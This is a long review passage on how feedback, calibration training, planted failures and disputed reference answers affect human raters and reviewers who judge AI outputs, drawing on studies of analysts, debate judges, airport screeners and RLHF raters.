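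Stone and Opel tested the two abilities in the same experiment. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. One group then received a personal calibration graph and advice, another heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

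| Slides and training | Accuracy, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, calibration feedback | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 points |
| Hard, lecture | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 points |
| Hard, no training | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 points |
| Easy, calibration feedback | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 points |
| Easy, lecture | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 points |
| Easy, no training | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 points |

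The calibration feedback reduced overconfidence without making people noticeably more accurate. On the hard slides, the lecture made them much more accurate and improved discrimination, but left them just as overconfident. On the easy slides, it made them more overconfident. Similarly, a rater who has just learned about chlorine gas might catch more dangerous cleaning advice but overestimate how much of it they catch.

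Calibration feedback can also overcorrect. On the easy slides, people who began only slightly overconfident ended up slightly underconfident, perhaps because the advice had particularly warned them against extreme probabilities. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) reports a clearer case of overcorrection among 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a three-to-four-hour commercial course. The course combined feedback with exercises such as assuming an estimate is wrong and thinking of reasons why.

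Before and after the course, the analysts judged true-or-false statements about city populations and gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. They began overconfident about the ranges and underconfident about the statements. Afterwards they were less confident about both, which reduced their overconfidence about the ranges but worsened their underconfidence about the statements. Averaged over the two tasks, their bias fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but the final figure is so small mainly because overconfidence about the ranges cancelled out underconfidence about the statements.

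The study had no untrained group, so some of the change might have come from taking the test twice. Still, practice alone wouldn't obviously make people less confident on both tasks. An employer should check whether its raters are overconfident before buying training that lowers their confidence.

The analysts' results also cast doubt on whether calibration learned on one task transfers to another. Both tasks were about city populations, yet analysts who improved more on one did not tend to improve more on the other. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest transfer to several related tasks and none to two others. A rater who learns how sure to be about medical advice may therefore still be badly calibrated about computer code.

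Forecasting research on real-world questions is more encouraging. The Good Judgment Project recruited people to forecast world events, and Kelly and Mandel cite a 2017 analysis by Moore and colleagues in which training that included performance feedback was associated with better calibration, mostly because people became less overconfident. The training had other parts too, so the feedback may not explain the improvement. In an experiment on stock prices, Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) found that simple feedback on outcomes improved calibration but not forecasting skill, while more detailed feedback did improve skill.

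Some professionals become well calibrated without taking a course. Kelly and Mandel mention weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who all find out soon after a judgment whether they were right. Raters usually get this feedback only on gold items.

### Learning to read an AI's confidence

Raters who use an AI assistant also have to decide how much to trust its confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether 200 people could learn this from feedback. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

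The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed. In the standard condition, its answers were usually right when its confidence was above 50%. That threshold was about 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. In the reversed condition, the AI was more often right when its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
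|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was too confident or not confident enough about as well as they learned to use the standard one. Li and Steyvers described this learning with the equation

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c/(1 − c)),

where c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the probability that the person gives to its being right. The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, both numbers shift in proportion to how far v was from the outcome. At a stated confidence of 50%, the last term is zero, so v depends only on b. In the overconfident condition, b started at about 0.6 and ended at about −1.9. This means that the average participant at first treated "50% sure" as a 65% chance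 of being right, and by the end treated it as a 13% chance.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that condition were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others. Those who failed had mostly learned to ignore the AI's confidence (their w ended near zero), but not to treat high confidence as a sign of error and low confidence as a sign of accuracy. An employer who finds that an assistant's confidence is reversed for some kind of question should fix or hide the display rather than rely on raters to adapt.

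The experiment made learning easier than it would be at work. The AI's confidence was so informative that a perfect observer could have reached 97% accuracy, and feedback was immediate. The experiment had no later test or new task, so we don't know whether the learning would last or transfer. Participants also couldn't check the AI's answer for themselves, which raters often can.

When people do have their own opinion, knowing that an AI is miscalibrated may not help them use it. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 126 people each. Participants guessed which city a photo showed, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the first experiment, only about 27% of those with a miscalibrated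 AI noticed the problem. In the second, participants got feedback on each practice task and the researchers told them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, after which about 75% described it correctly.

That figure partly reflects people remembering what they had been told. They also came to trust the AI's answers less and rejected more of its good advice, and their final answers did not become significantly more accurate. Feedback should therefore tell raters separately how often the assistant is right and how well its confidence matches its accuracy, because an AI that reports 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time may still give useful advice.

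### Judges of AI debates

The research closest to AI oversight is on debate, in which a human judge decides between two arguing systems. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about short stories they hadn't read, and human debaters who had read them stood in for AI systems. The judges gave a probability for each answer and decided when to end the debate. They then saw the correct answer and their score, and a leaderboard ranked them by average score.

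The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue the debate. This rule penalizes confident errors heavily. A judge who was 90% sure of the wrong answer lost 3.3 points, compared with 1.3 for one who was 60% sure. For the ten labels with six correct, always saying 90% would average −1.42, and always saying 60% would average −0.97. Like the Brier score, the rule gives people the best expected score when they state what they believe. Before judges committed, the screen showed them what they would score if they were right and if they were wrong.

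With two human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 17 when they heard from only one human adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But when debate judges were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. In a third of the debates they judged wrongly, they had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds. All of the judges received feedback, so we can't tell how much it helped.

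In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges of AI debates received feedback only during their initial training. During the four-week test phase, judges who read a finished debate were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. If anything, they were underconfident. Judges' confidence can evidently stay useful for weeks without further feedback, but the study had no untrained group, so these judges may have known how sure to be from the start.

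People with no such training do worse, at least on other questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), members of the public judged debates about unfamiliar science and technology. After reading a debate, they were right 61% of the time. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. The other 72% must therefore have been right about 56% of the time, not much better than guessing. Training isn't the only possible reason for the gap between the two studies, because the questions were different and Khan's debaters could show judges verified quotations from the text.

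How judges receive evidence can also change their calibration, even without feedback on past judgments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that the average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 among judges who read an AI debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 among those who talked with a single AI adviser. Both groups started out worse than someone who always says 50%, and only the debate group ended up better. Giving raters one persuasive assistant could undo the benefit of calibration training.

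### Choosing what a second reader checks

Suppose a company can afford second readings for 200 of a rater's 1,000 labels, and the rater is well calibrated.

| Stated confidence | Labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 30 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 |
| 60% | 200 | 80 |

If the company picks 200 labels at random, the second reader will see about 30 of the 150 errors. If it picks the 200 labels that the rater was least sure of, the reader will see 80. A rater who said 85% for all 1,000 labels would be just as well calibrated, but the company could do no better than pick at random.

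Picking the least confident labels requires only discrimination. If this rater were overconfident and said 99%, 90% and 80% instead, the same 200 labels would go to the second reader. Calibration matters when the company has to decide how many labels to check, or compare labels from different raters. For example, suppose a second reading costs $2 and catches three quarters of errors, and an error that gets through costs $20. A second reading is worth paying for if

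(chance of error) × 0.75 × $20 > $2,

which means that the company should check any label with confidence below about 87%. The rater who said 90% and was right six times out of ten would never get a second reader under this rule, even though 40% of their labels were wrong.

The company can correct a rater's miscalibrated confidence without training the rater. If gold items show that a rater who says "90%" is right 60% of the time, software can replace the 90% with 60%. Software can't similarly correct a rater who says 60% for everything, because that rater's confidence doesn't distinguish right labels from wrong ones. This is a reason to spend more of the training budget on discrimination, through explanations of errors and correctness feedback, than on calibration graphs.

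Raters still benefit from knowing how sure to be, because they make some decisions before anyone sees the label. For example, the bleach rater felt no need to search, and some of Michael's judges stopped a debate too soon. One session with a calibration graph takes little time, and the older experiments suggest that it provides most of the benefit.

The graph needs plenty of gold items, though. If a perfectly calibrated rater is 95% sure of each of 20 gold items, they have about a one-in-four chance of getting 18 or fewer right, and a weekly report would wrongly show them as overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff based each round of feedback on 200 answers, which a company could match by combining several weeks of gold items. It should report different kinds of item separately where it has enough of them, since calibration transfers poorly from one kind to another.

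Asking raters "How likely is it that this reply is harmful?" as well as how sure they are of their label also helps. Stone and Opel followed earlier researchers' advice to phrase their questions this way because it measures discrimination better. The answers also show whether a rater is well calibrated when flagging replies but overconfident when passing them, which is the more dangerous mistake.

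Even a good rater will be confident in some wrong labels. In the table, the rater was 95% sure of 30 of the 150 wrong labels, and a rule that checks only doubtful labels would miss all 30. Nobody would have looked at the bleach reply again without a random check of confident labels, so the company should set aside part of its budget for such checks.

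## Does feedback keep reviewers alert when failures are rare?

Someone who checks confident labels at random will find that nearly all of them are right. Failures are also rare in most oversight work, because a finished chatbot gives far more acceptable replies than harmful ones. If 1% of replies are harmful and a reviewer (here, a rater whose job is to flag bad outputs) is told whether each judgment was correct, the reviewer will mostly hear that there was no problem. That feedback is accurate, but a reviewer can learn from it to stop flagging.

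### Ability and willingness

Signal detection theory separately measures how well someone can distinguish two kinds of case and how willing they are to raise an alarm. Suppose a reviewer's level of suspicion follows a bell curve for harmless replies and the same curve, shifted upwards, for harmful ones. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Their criterion, or alarm threshold, is the level of suspicion at which they flag a reply.

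An employer can work out sensitivity from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1). A reviewer who flags 84% of harmful replies and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. Another who flags 58% and 3.6% has a d′ of 0.2 − (−1.8), which is also 2. They are equally good at telling the replies apart, but the second needs to be more suspicious before flagging. Teaching reviewers about chlorine gas should raise their sensitivity. Telling them to be more careful may only lower their threshold, so that they catch more harmful replies but raise more false alarms.

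### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on how common failures are and what each outcome is worth. Flagging a reply is worthwhile if

P(harmful) × (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss) > P(harmless) × (benefit of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm),

where both probabilities take into account what the reviewer has read. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a reply is harmful equal the odds before reading it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the reply were harmful than if it were harmless. The reviewer should therefore flag the reply if

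likelihood ratio > (share harmless / share harmful) × (benefit of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss).

A reviewer who wants only to maximize accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so the last fraction is 1. That reviewer should flag replies with a likelihood ratio above 1 when half of all replies are harmful, but above 99 when only 1% are. The table shows the best threshold for a reviewer with a d′ of 2, counting only the harm from errors.

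| Share harmful | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Flag above a ratio of | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 20 | 4.95 | 58% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 84% | 16% |

Suppose this reviewer moves from a practice set with 50% failures to 10,000 ordinary replies, of which 100 are harmful. If they keep the same threshold, they catch 84 harmful replies and wrongly flag about 1,570 harmless ones. With correctness feedback, they learn that 19 out of 20 of their flags were wrong and nearly all their passes were right, so the obvious response is to flag less. At the threshold that maximises accuracy, they catch only 10 of the 100 harmful replies, but their accuracy rises from 84% to just over 99%.

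The reviewers' ability hasn't changed, and they have correctly worked out how to avoid being told they are wrong. An employer who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm has to tell reviewers so, because correctness feedback treats the two errors alike. People respond to such stakes. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity still affected their performance more than reward did.

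### What rarity does to people

In a 2005 study of simulated baggage screening by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Rarity affects professionals too. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 100 test cases into a hospital's normal mammography work. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the participants missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

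*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between rare and common targets. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare (effect size 1.80), but rarity had no clear effect on their sensitivity (0.13). The 1.80 estimate is probably too high, because smaller studies found larger shifts. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from a reviewer who maximises accuracy.

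The shift was 0.97 larger in experiments that gave feedback after every image than in experiments that gave none. This is a correlation across studies, but some direct experiments support it. Caruso and colleagues cite work by Lyu and others in which novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. When the cells were rare, both groups became more reluctant to report them if they got feedback, but the change was not significant without feedback. In the meta-analysis, feedback at the end of a block of images had no reliable effect, though all six estimates of that effect came from one publication.

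Stopping feedback might replace too many misses with too many false alarms. When people sort items along a continuum, such as from mild to severe, and get no feedback, they tend to widen a category as its members become rarer. Rating harm is probably more like this than like looking for a gun in a suitcase, so raters without feedback might start flagging replies that they would once have passed.

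### Making failures more common, or seem so

Researchers have tried many ways to stop people missing rare targets, including making them respond more slowly. Wolfe and colleagues tested seven manipulations in 2007. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common. In the design that Chen and Howe (2016) describe in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people first practised on 300 X-ray images of luggage, half of which contained a target. They then judged 1,000 images without feedback, 2% of which contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted this task, with targets in half of the images and full feedback.

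People no longer missed a larger share of targets in the rare-target images than in the bursts. However, they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. The bursts added 40% to the work and contained 200 targets, compared with 20 in the ordinary images. Chen and Howe also note that a burst's effect wears off within a few dozen images. But two later studies, of newly trained airport screeners and of laboratory staff checking for cervical cancer, found that bursts also improved sensitivity.

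Spreading extra targets throughout a task may work as well as showing them in one burst. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. Students found more of these Ts, without raising more false alarms, when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. The added displays either came in one burst or were spread throughout the task, and in the spread-out version every one contained a T.

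In a follow-up experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Planting rude replies might therefore do little to help a reviewer catch dangerous chemical advice. Another follow-up suggested that the added targets helped because people came to expect more targets, rather than because of the feedback alone.

Researchers have also changed people's expectations by giving them false feedback. Kunar and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Schwark and others in which people searched for letters and, on 20% of the displays without a target, were wrongly told that they had missed one. They missed fewer real targets but raised more false alarms. They also won and lost points for their answers, so the false feedback was not the only incentive.

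Kunar and colleagues tested false feedback without points. Sixty people with no medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. After each of the first four blocks, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%, regardless of their real performance. This group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback (an effect size of 1.63) but raised more false alarms (1.29), and the two groups did not differ significantly in their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without. Telling another group that they were doing better than average changed nothing. In a second experiment, false feedback about both kinds of error increased false alarms without reducing misses.

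### Planted threats at airports

Airports have planted targets in screeners' real work for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005) that the screener sees a message after finding a planted item, after missing one, and after raising an alarm when nothing was planted. The planted images are meant to measure screeners' performance and keep them alert.

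Hit rates on planted images measure screeners' detection ability reasonably well. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more planted items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. A hit rate one standard deviation higher on planted images went with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests and a higher share of the planted ones, so the planted items were probably easier to find.

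There is less evidence that planting images keeps screeners alert. Hit rates on planted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues point out that the screeners may just have become familiar with the images. Every screener saw planted images, so there was no comparison group. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, cites another airport study in which hit rates on planted images began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, so planting evidently didn't prevent the decline.

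The rate at which threats are planted may be one reason. At Buser's airport, the software put a threat in 2.9% of bags. That is far above the real rate of bombs, but still within the 2% to 5% range used in most of the rare-target conditions in Caruso's meta-analysis. Becker's scattered displays, by contrast, raised the overall share of displays with targets from 10% to 25%.

Planting fake threats can also create new mistakes. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), about one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The researchers estimated that without this misalignment screeners would miss 12.8% of planted items instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, but learning to spot bad editing doesn't teach screeners to spot bombs.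 Buser and colleagues add that a screener may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when the system reports that nothing was planted.

### Deceiving reviewers, or telling them in advance

False feedback deceives workers about their own performance. A volunteer in an experiment can learn the truth an hour later, but an employee might spend months believing they are bad at their job, and could lose pay or work over errors they never made. Reviewers who discover the deception would also have good reason to distrust later feedback, including accurate corrections.

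False feedback would also do more damage in AI oversight than in a letter search. Someone looking for a T already knows what a T looks like, while raters learn what counts as harmful partly from feedback. If an employer falsely tells a rater that they missed a problem in a reply recommending vinegar alone, the rater may start flagging safe cleaning advice. False overall miss rates, like those in Kunar's experiment, would at least not mislabel any particular reply.

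Employers have honest ways to get an effect similar to that of false reports, which weakens the case that a few false reports are justified if they prevent serious harm. In another of Kunar's experiments, people missed fewer cancers after the researchers emphasised the medical importance of the task. An employer that plants failures can also tell reviewers their true miss rate. "You missed 8 of the last 20 planted failures" may be as sobering as an invented figure, and the reviewer can learn from the eight replies they missed.

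Planted failures still work to some extent when people know about them. Chen and Howe told participants that they would add many images with targets, explained why, and said that only these images would come with feedback. The added images raised the share with targets from 4% to 44%. To keep the workload the same, one person instead of two examined each ordinary image. The researchers compared this with standard double reading, in which a third person settles disagreements.

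When the targets were letters, the planted images probably increased hits and perhaps false alarms. When the targets were faint blobs that looked more like tumours, hits probably also rose, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. At that rate, 1,000 images, 40 of them with targets, would produce about 190 false alarms. Chen and Howe concluded that hospitals shouldn't adopt the method. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment. Nobody compared disclosed with undisclosed planting, so we don't know whether secrecy would have made the effect larger.

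These results support telling reviewers that planted failures exist, but not which replies they are. An employer would lose little by doing this, since airport screeners also know about the system.

### From suitcases to agents' logs

The arithmetic of the alarm threshold applies to any yes-or-no judgment, including whether an AI reply is harmful. The problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Suppose 1% of agents' logs contain a harmful action and each log has 200 steps. If each bad log contains one such action, a reviewer who checks every step will see only one harmful step in 20,000 on average.

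*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing only an agent's outputs can't reliably catch its errors, so people need to supervise it while it works.

But finding a flaw in an agent's work often takes more than looking carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents tested and examined the agents' work, but when a defect was hidden, their checks didn't produce the evidence needed to reveal it, and they sometimes misread the results. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught defects much more often on some than on others. Even with a lower alarm threshold, they would not have known which test to run. So planted failures for this kind of work should come with an explanation of the check that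 would have revealed the problem. Visible failures sometimes led people to look more closely, but, as with a burst, the effect didn't always last.

Unlike a radar signal, a log stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can go back. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar contrast between classic vigilance experiments, where the signals quickly disappeared, and medical images, which stay on the screen until the reader moves on. The danger with a log is that the reviewer will stop reading too soon. In Chen and Howe's letter experiment, people took 23 seconds to decide that a target was absent when there were planted images, compared with 14 seconds without them. The blob experiment showed no such difference, so we can't be sure that planting would make people read further into a log.

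A company could try this with reviewers who each read 200 replies a day, about two of them harmful. Adding 20 planted failures would raise the share of harmful replies from 1% to 10% and the workload by a tenth. The planted replies should cover the kinds of failure the company most fears, look like real ones, and stay out of the training data. Reviewers should hear at once about any they miss. When a reviewer flags an ordinary reply, the system should send it to a second reader, not report that nothing was planted. The company should also plant some harmless replies that look alarming, because otherwise it will see the extra hits but not the extra false alarms. (Paying or dismissing people on the basis of these items raises separate problems.)

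Reviewers who catch more planted failures may not catch more real ones. To test whether they do, the company could give planted failures to a random half of its reviewers, then have other people reread a random sample of the ordinary replies each group reviewed. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of real failures caught would take about 150 real failures per group. If one reply in 100 contains a failure, that requires rereading about 15,000 replies per group.

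## What can feedback do when the correct answer is unknown or disputed?

A planted failure has a known answer because the employer chose it for being harmful, but many of the outputs that raters judge don't have one. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have felt hopeless for weeks. The chatbot replies kindly and suggests seeing a therapist, but doesn't mention that it is an AI. A rater scores how well the reply sets boundaries, meaning how clear it is about what a chatbot can't do, and gives it 4 out of 5. The employer's reference answer is 2. It is harder to say what this rater got wrong than it was for the rater who passed the bleach reply, who was wrong about chemistry.

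### Whose answer counts

Coyne describes three accounts of what raters are for. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at, provide evidence, or have their own authority to decide how the system should behave. The evidence can be about facts or about public opinion, so telling a rater "you were wrong" could mean four different things, depending on the rater's role.

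| What raters provide | What "you were wrong" means here | What could overturn the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgment | The designers would have given the reply a 2 | The designers change their minds |
| Evidence about facts | Replies like this mislead or harm users | Data on what users believed or did |
| Evidence about public opinion | Most people would want a clearer warning | A survey |
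| Their own authority | Nothing, if the rater read the reply and gave a reasonable view | The raters' own collective decision |

Correctness feedback is simplest when raters represent the designers' opinions, as they did for InstructGPT, because those opinions are the standard for a correct rating. When raters instead provide evidence about facts, the employer's reference answer may be wrong, so a rater's disagreement is a reason to check it.

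Evidence about public opinion needs more care. It can correct a rater who is wrong about what most people think. But if the company recruited a representative sample to give their own views, correcting those views would be like telling people in an opinion poll how to answer.

Raters with authority of their own resemble a small legislature. Coyne argues that this authority comes from their being a random or representative group and from the company's agreement to be bound by their decisions. The company then can't select raters for agreeing with its designers or overrule them when they disagree. It also can't teach them its standards through worked examples, which rules out frame-of-reference training, however much that training improves agreement with experts. The company can still tell raters when they have misread a reply.

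Instructions often leave raters to guess whose standard to apply. Coyne points out that OpenAI asked its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Some raters may not find out until they are first corrected. A company could train raters to match its own views and then present their labels as the public's judgments, which would make it look less responsible for the results than it is.

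Coyne's remedy is to split the task. Designers would decide matters of style, evidence would settle questions of fact, and a representative group would decide how the chatbot should handle political controversies. In the reply to the hopeless user, whether a helpline number works is a question of fact, and the designers would decide how warm the tone should be. Whether chatbots must always say that they are AI might be a question for the public. An employer can correct raters on the helpline number and the tone without settling that question.

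### Training people to follow the algorithm's rule

Feedback can also train raters towards a standard that comes from the learning algorithm. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to choose by the rule that an algorithm assumes they use. Participants learned a game in which a van drives around a grid. In a simplified version, each move loses a point, each coin earns a point and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, and the algorithm had to infer the rewards from their choices alone.

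Suppose the van starts six moves from its destination. On path A it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. On path B it drives three moves towards the destination and picks up none.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points so far (partial return) | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best possible final score | −1 − 9 + 50 = 40 | −3 − 3 + 50 = 44 |
| Regret | 44 − 40 = 4 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

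Partial return is the number of points earned on the path itself. Regret is how far the path lowers the best score still available, which was 44 at the start. Either can be turned into a prediction about which path people will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(value of A − value of B),

where σ turns a number into a probability, as it did for the reward model, and the value is either partial return or minus the regret. Under partial return, the chance that someone prefers path A is σ(2), or 88%. Under regret it is σ(−4), or 2%. An algorithm that assumes partial return would misread people who chose path B because it led to the destination. It might conclude that coins are bad.

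Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to learn partial return, learn regret, or receive no training in either, until each group had 10 usable participants. The trained groups practised on 18 pairs of paths. On the last 12, they found out whether they had chosen correctly and read why one path was better. Everyone then judged 50 new pairs without feedback. In a follow-up experiment, other people had the same training but then judged paths in a different game, with a spaceship and different rewards.

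| Rule and task | Choices that fit the rule, untrained | Choices that fit the rule, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Regret, same game | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Partial return, new game | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Regret, new game | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Training in partial return greatly changed people's choices and transferred to the new game. Training in regret had a smaller effect, perhaps because untrained people already leaned towards it, and didn't transfer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect it didn't transfer because people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second game. In the follow-up, the regret group did find it harder to focus than the partial-return group and felt less able to work out the number they needed.

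Training doesn't explain all of the gains. The trained groups answered a different question, such as which path had the highest score so far, while the untrained group said which path they preferred. In a separate experiment with nine people per group, changing only the question raised agreement with partial return from 54.8% to 65.2%, about half the gain from training. The researchers also excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the untrained and partial-return groups for poor comprehension or attention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. With 10 people left in each group, one or two unusual participants could change the percentages noticeably.

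Better agreement with the rule didn't always improve the learned reward. In the original game, regret training more often produced a reward that made the van drive almost perfectly. Partial-return training produced worse results than no training, probably because the algorithm's data included few paths that ended early. If both paths have three moves, adding a point for every move adds three to each total, so people's choices can't show whether the reward includes that extra point. If the learned reward gives the van points for moving, the van may never stop to deliver anything. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path ended early.

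In the new game, both kinds of training led to better learned rewards. It is hard to say why regret training helped, since that training hadn't changed how often people followed the rule.

One objection to this approach is that engineers should instead fit the algorithm to people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change what people want, only how people express it. Their experiment can't test this, because they told all the participants what the rewards were. Participants also seem to have followed a rule they didn't fully accept. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the group trained in partial return rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret.

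I would accept the reply only if the company remembers which rule it trained raters to use. The two rules make little difference when raters compare single responses, but they could matter in long conversations. Raters who judge how the conversation has gone so far might prefer reassuring the hopeless user, while raters who judge where it is heading might prefer persuading them to see a therapist. If the company trained raters to judge the conversation so far, it would be wrong to conclude that they think reassurance is better for the user.

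### Unstable preferences

The reply also depends on people having settled preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which the same person rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points.

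Telling the first person that 50 was the wrong score for a greeting would teach them nothing useful, since they probably had no opinion about it. The employer should drop the item. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. They may have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other, so a clearer question would help more than a correction.

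An employer might instead reward consistency, or keep only the most consistent raters, but this can shift the labels in one direction. In data on harmful prompts, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Consistent raters may be more careful, but a rater who scores nearly everything 100 will also be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

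### Experts who disagree for good reasons

Some disagreements are stable and well considered. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented users with mental-health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences, much as in frame-of-reference training. They then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria.

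The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight qualities they rated. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning hallucinations and suicide, and least about those concerning ADHD.

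Interviews helped explain the low figure for boundaries. One psychiatrist gave high scores only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2, so their average score for those 163 replies was a 3, which represents neither view.

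Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible position. They seem right about the underlying disagreement, but a better form could isolate it. Both psychiatrists would presumably agree on whether a reply discloses that it comes from an AI, so raters could score that separately from whether it should. The study also had only three raters, and each rated every reply once, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with themselves. And the intraclass correlation falls when the replies are of similar quality, even if raters use the same standard.

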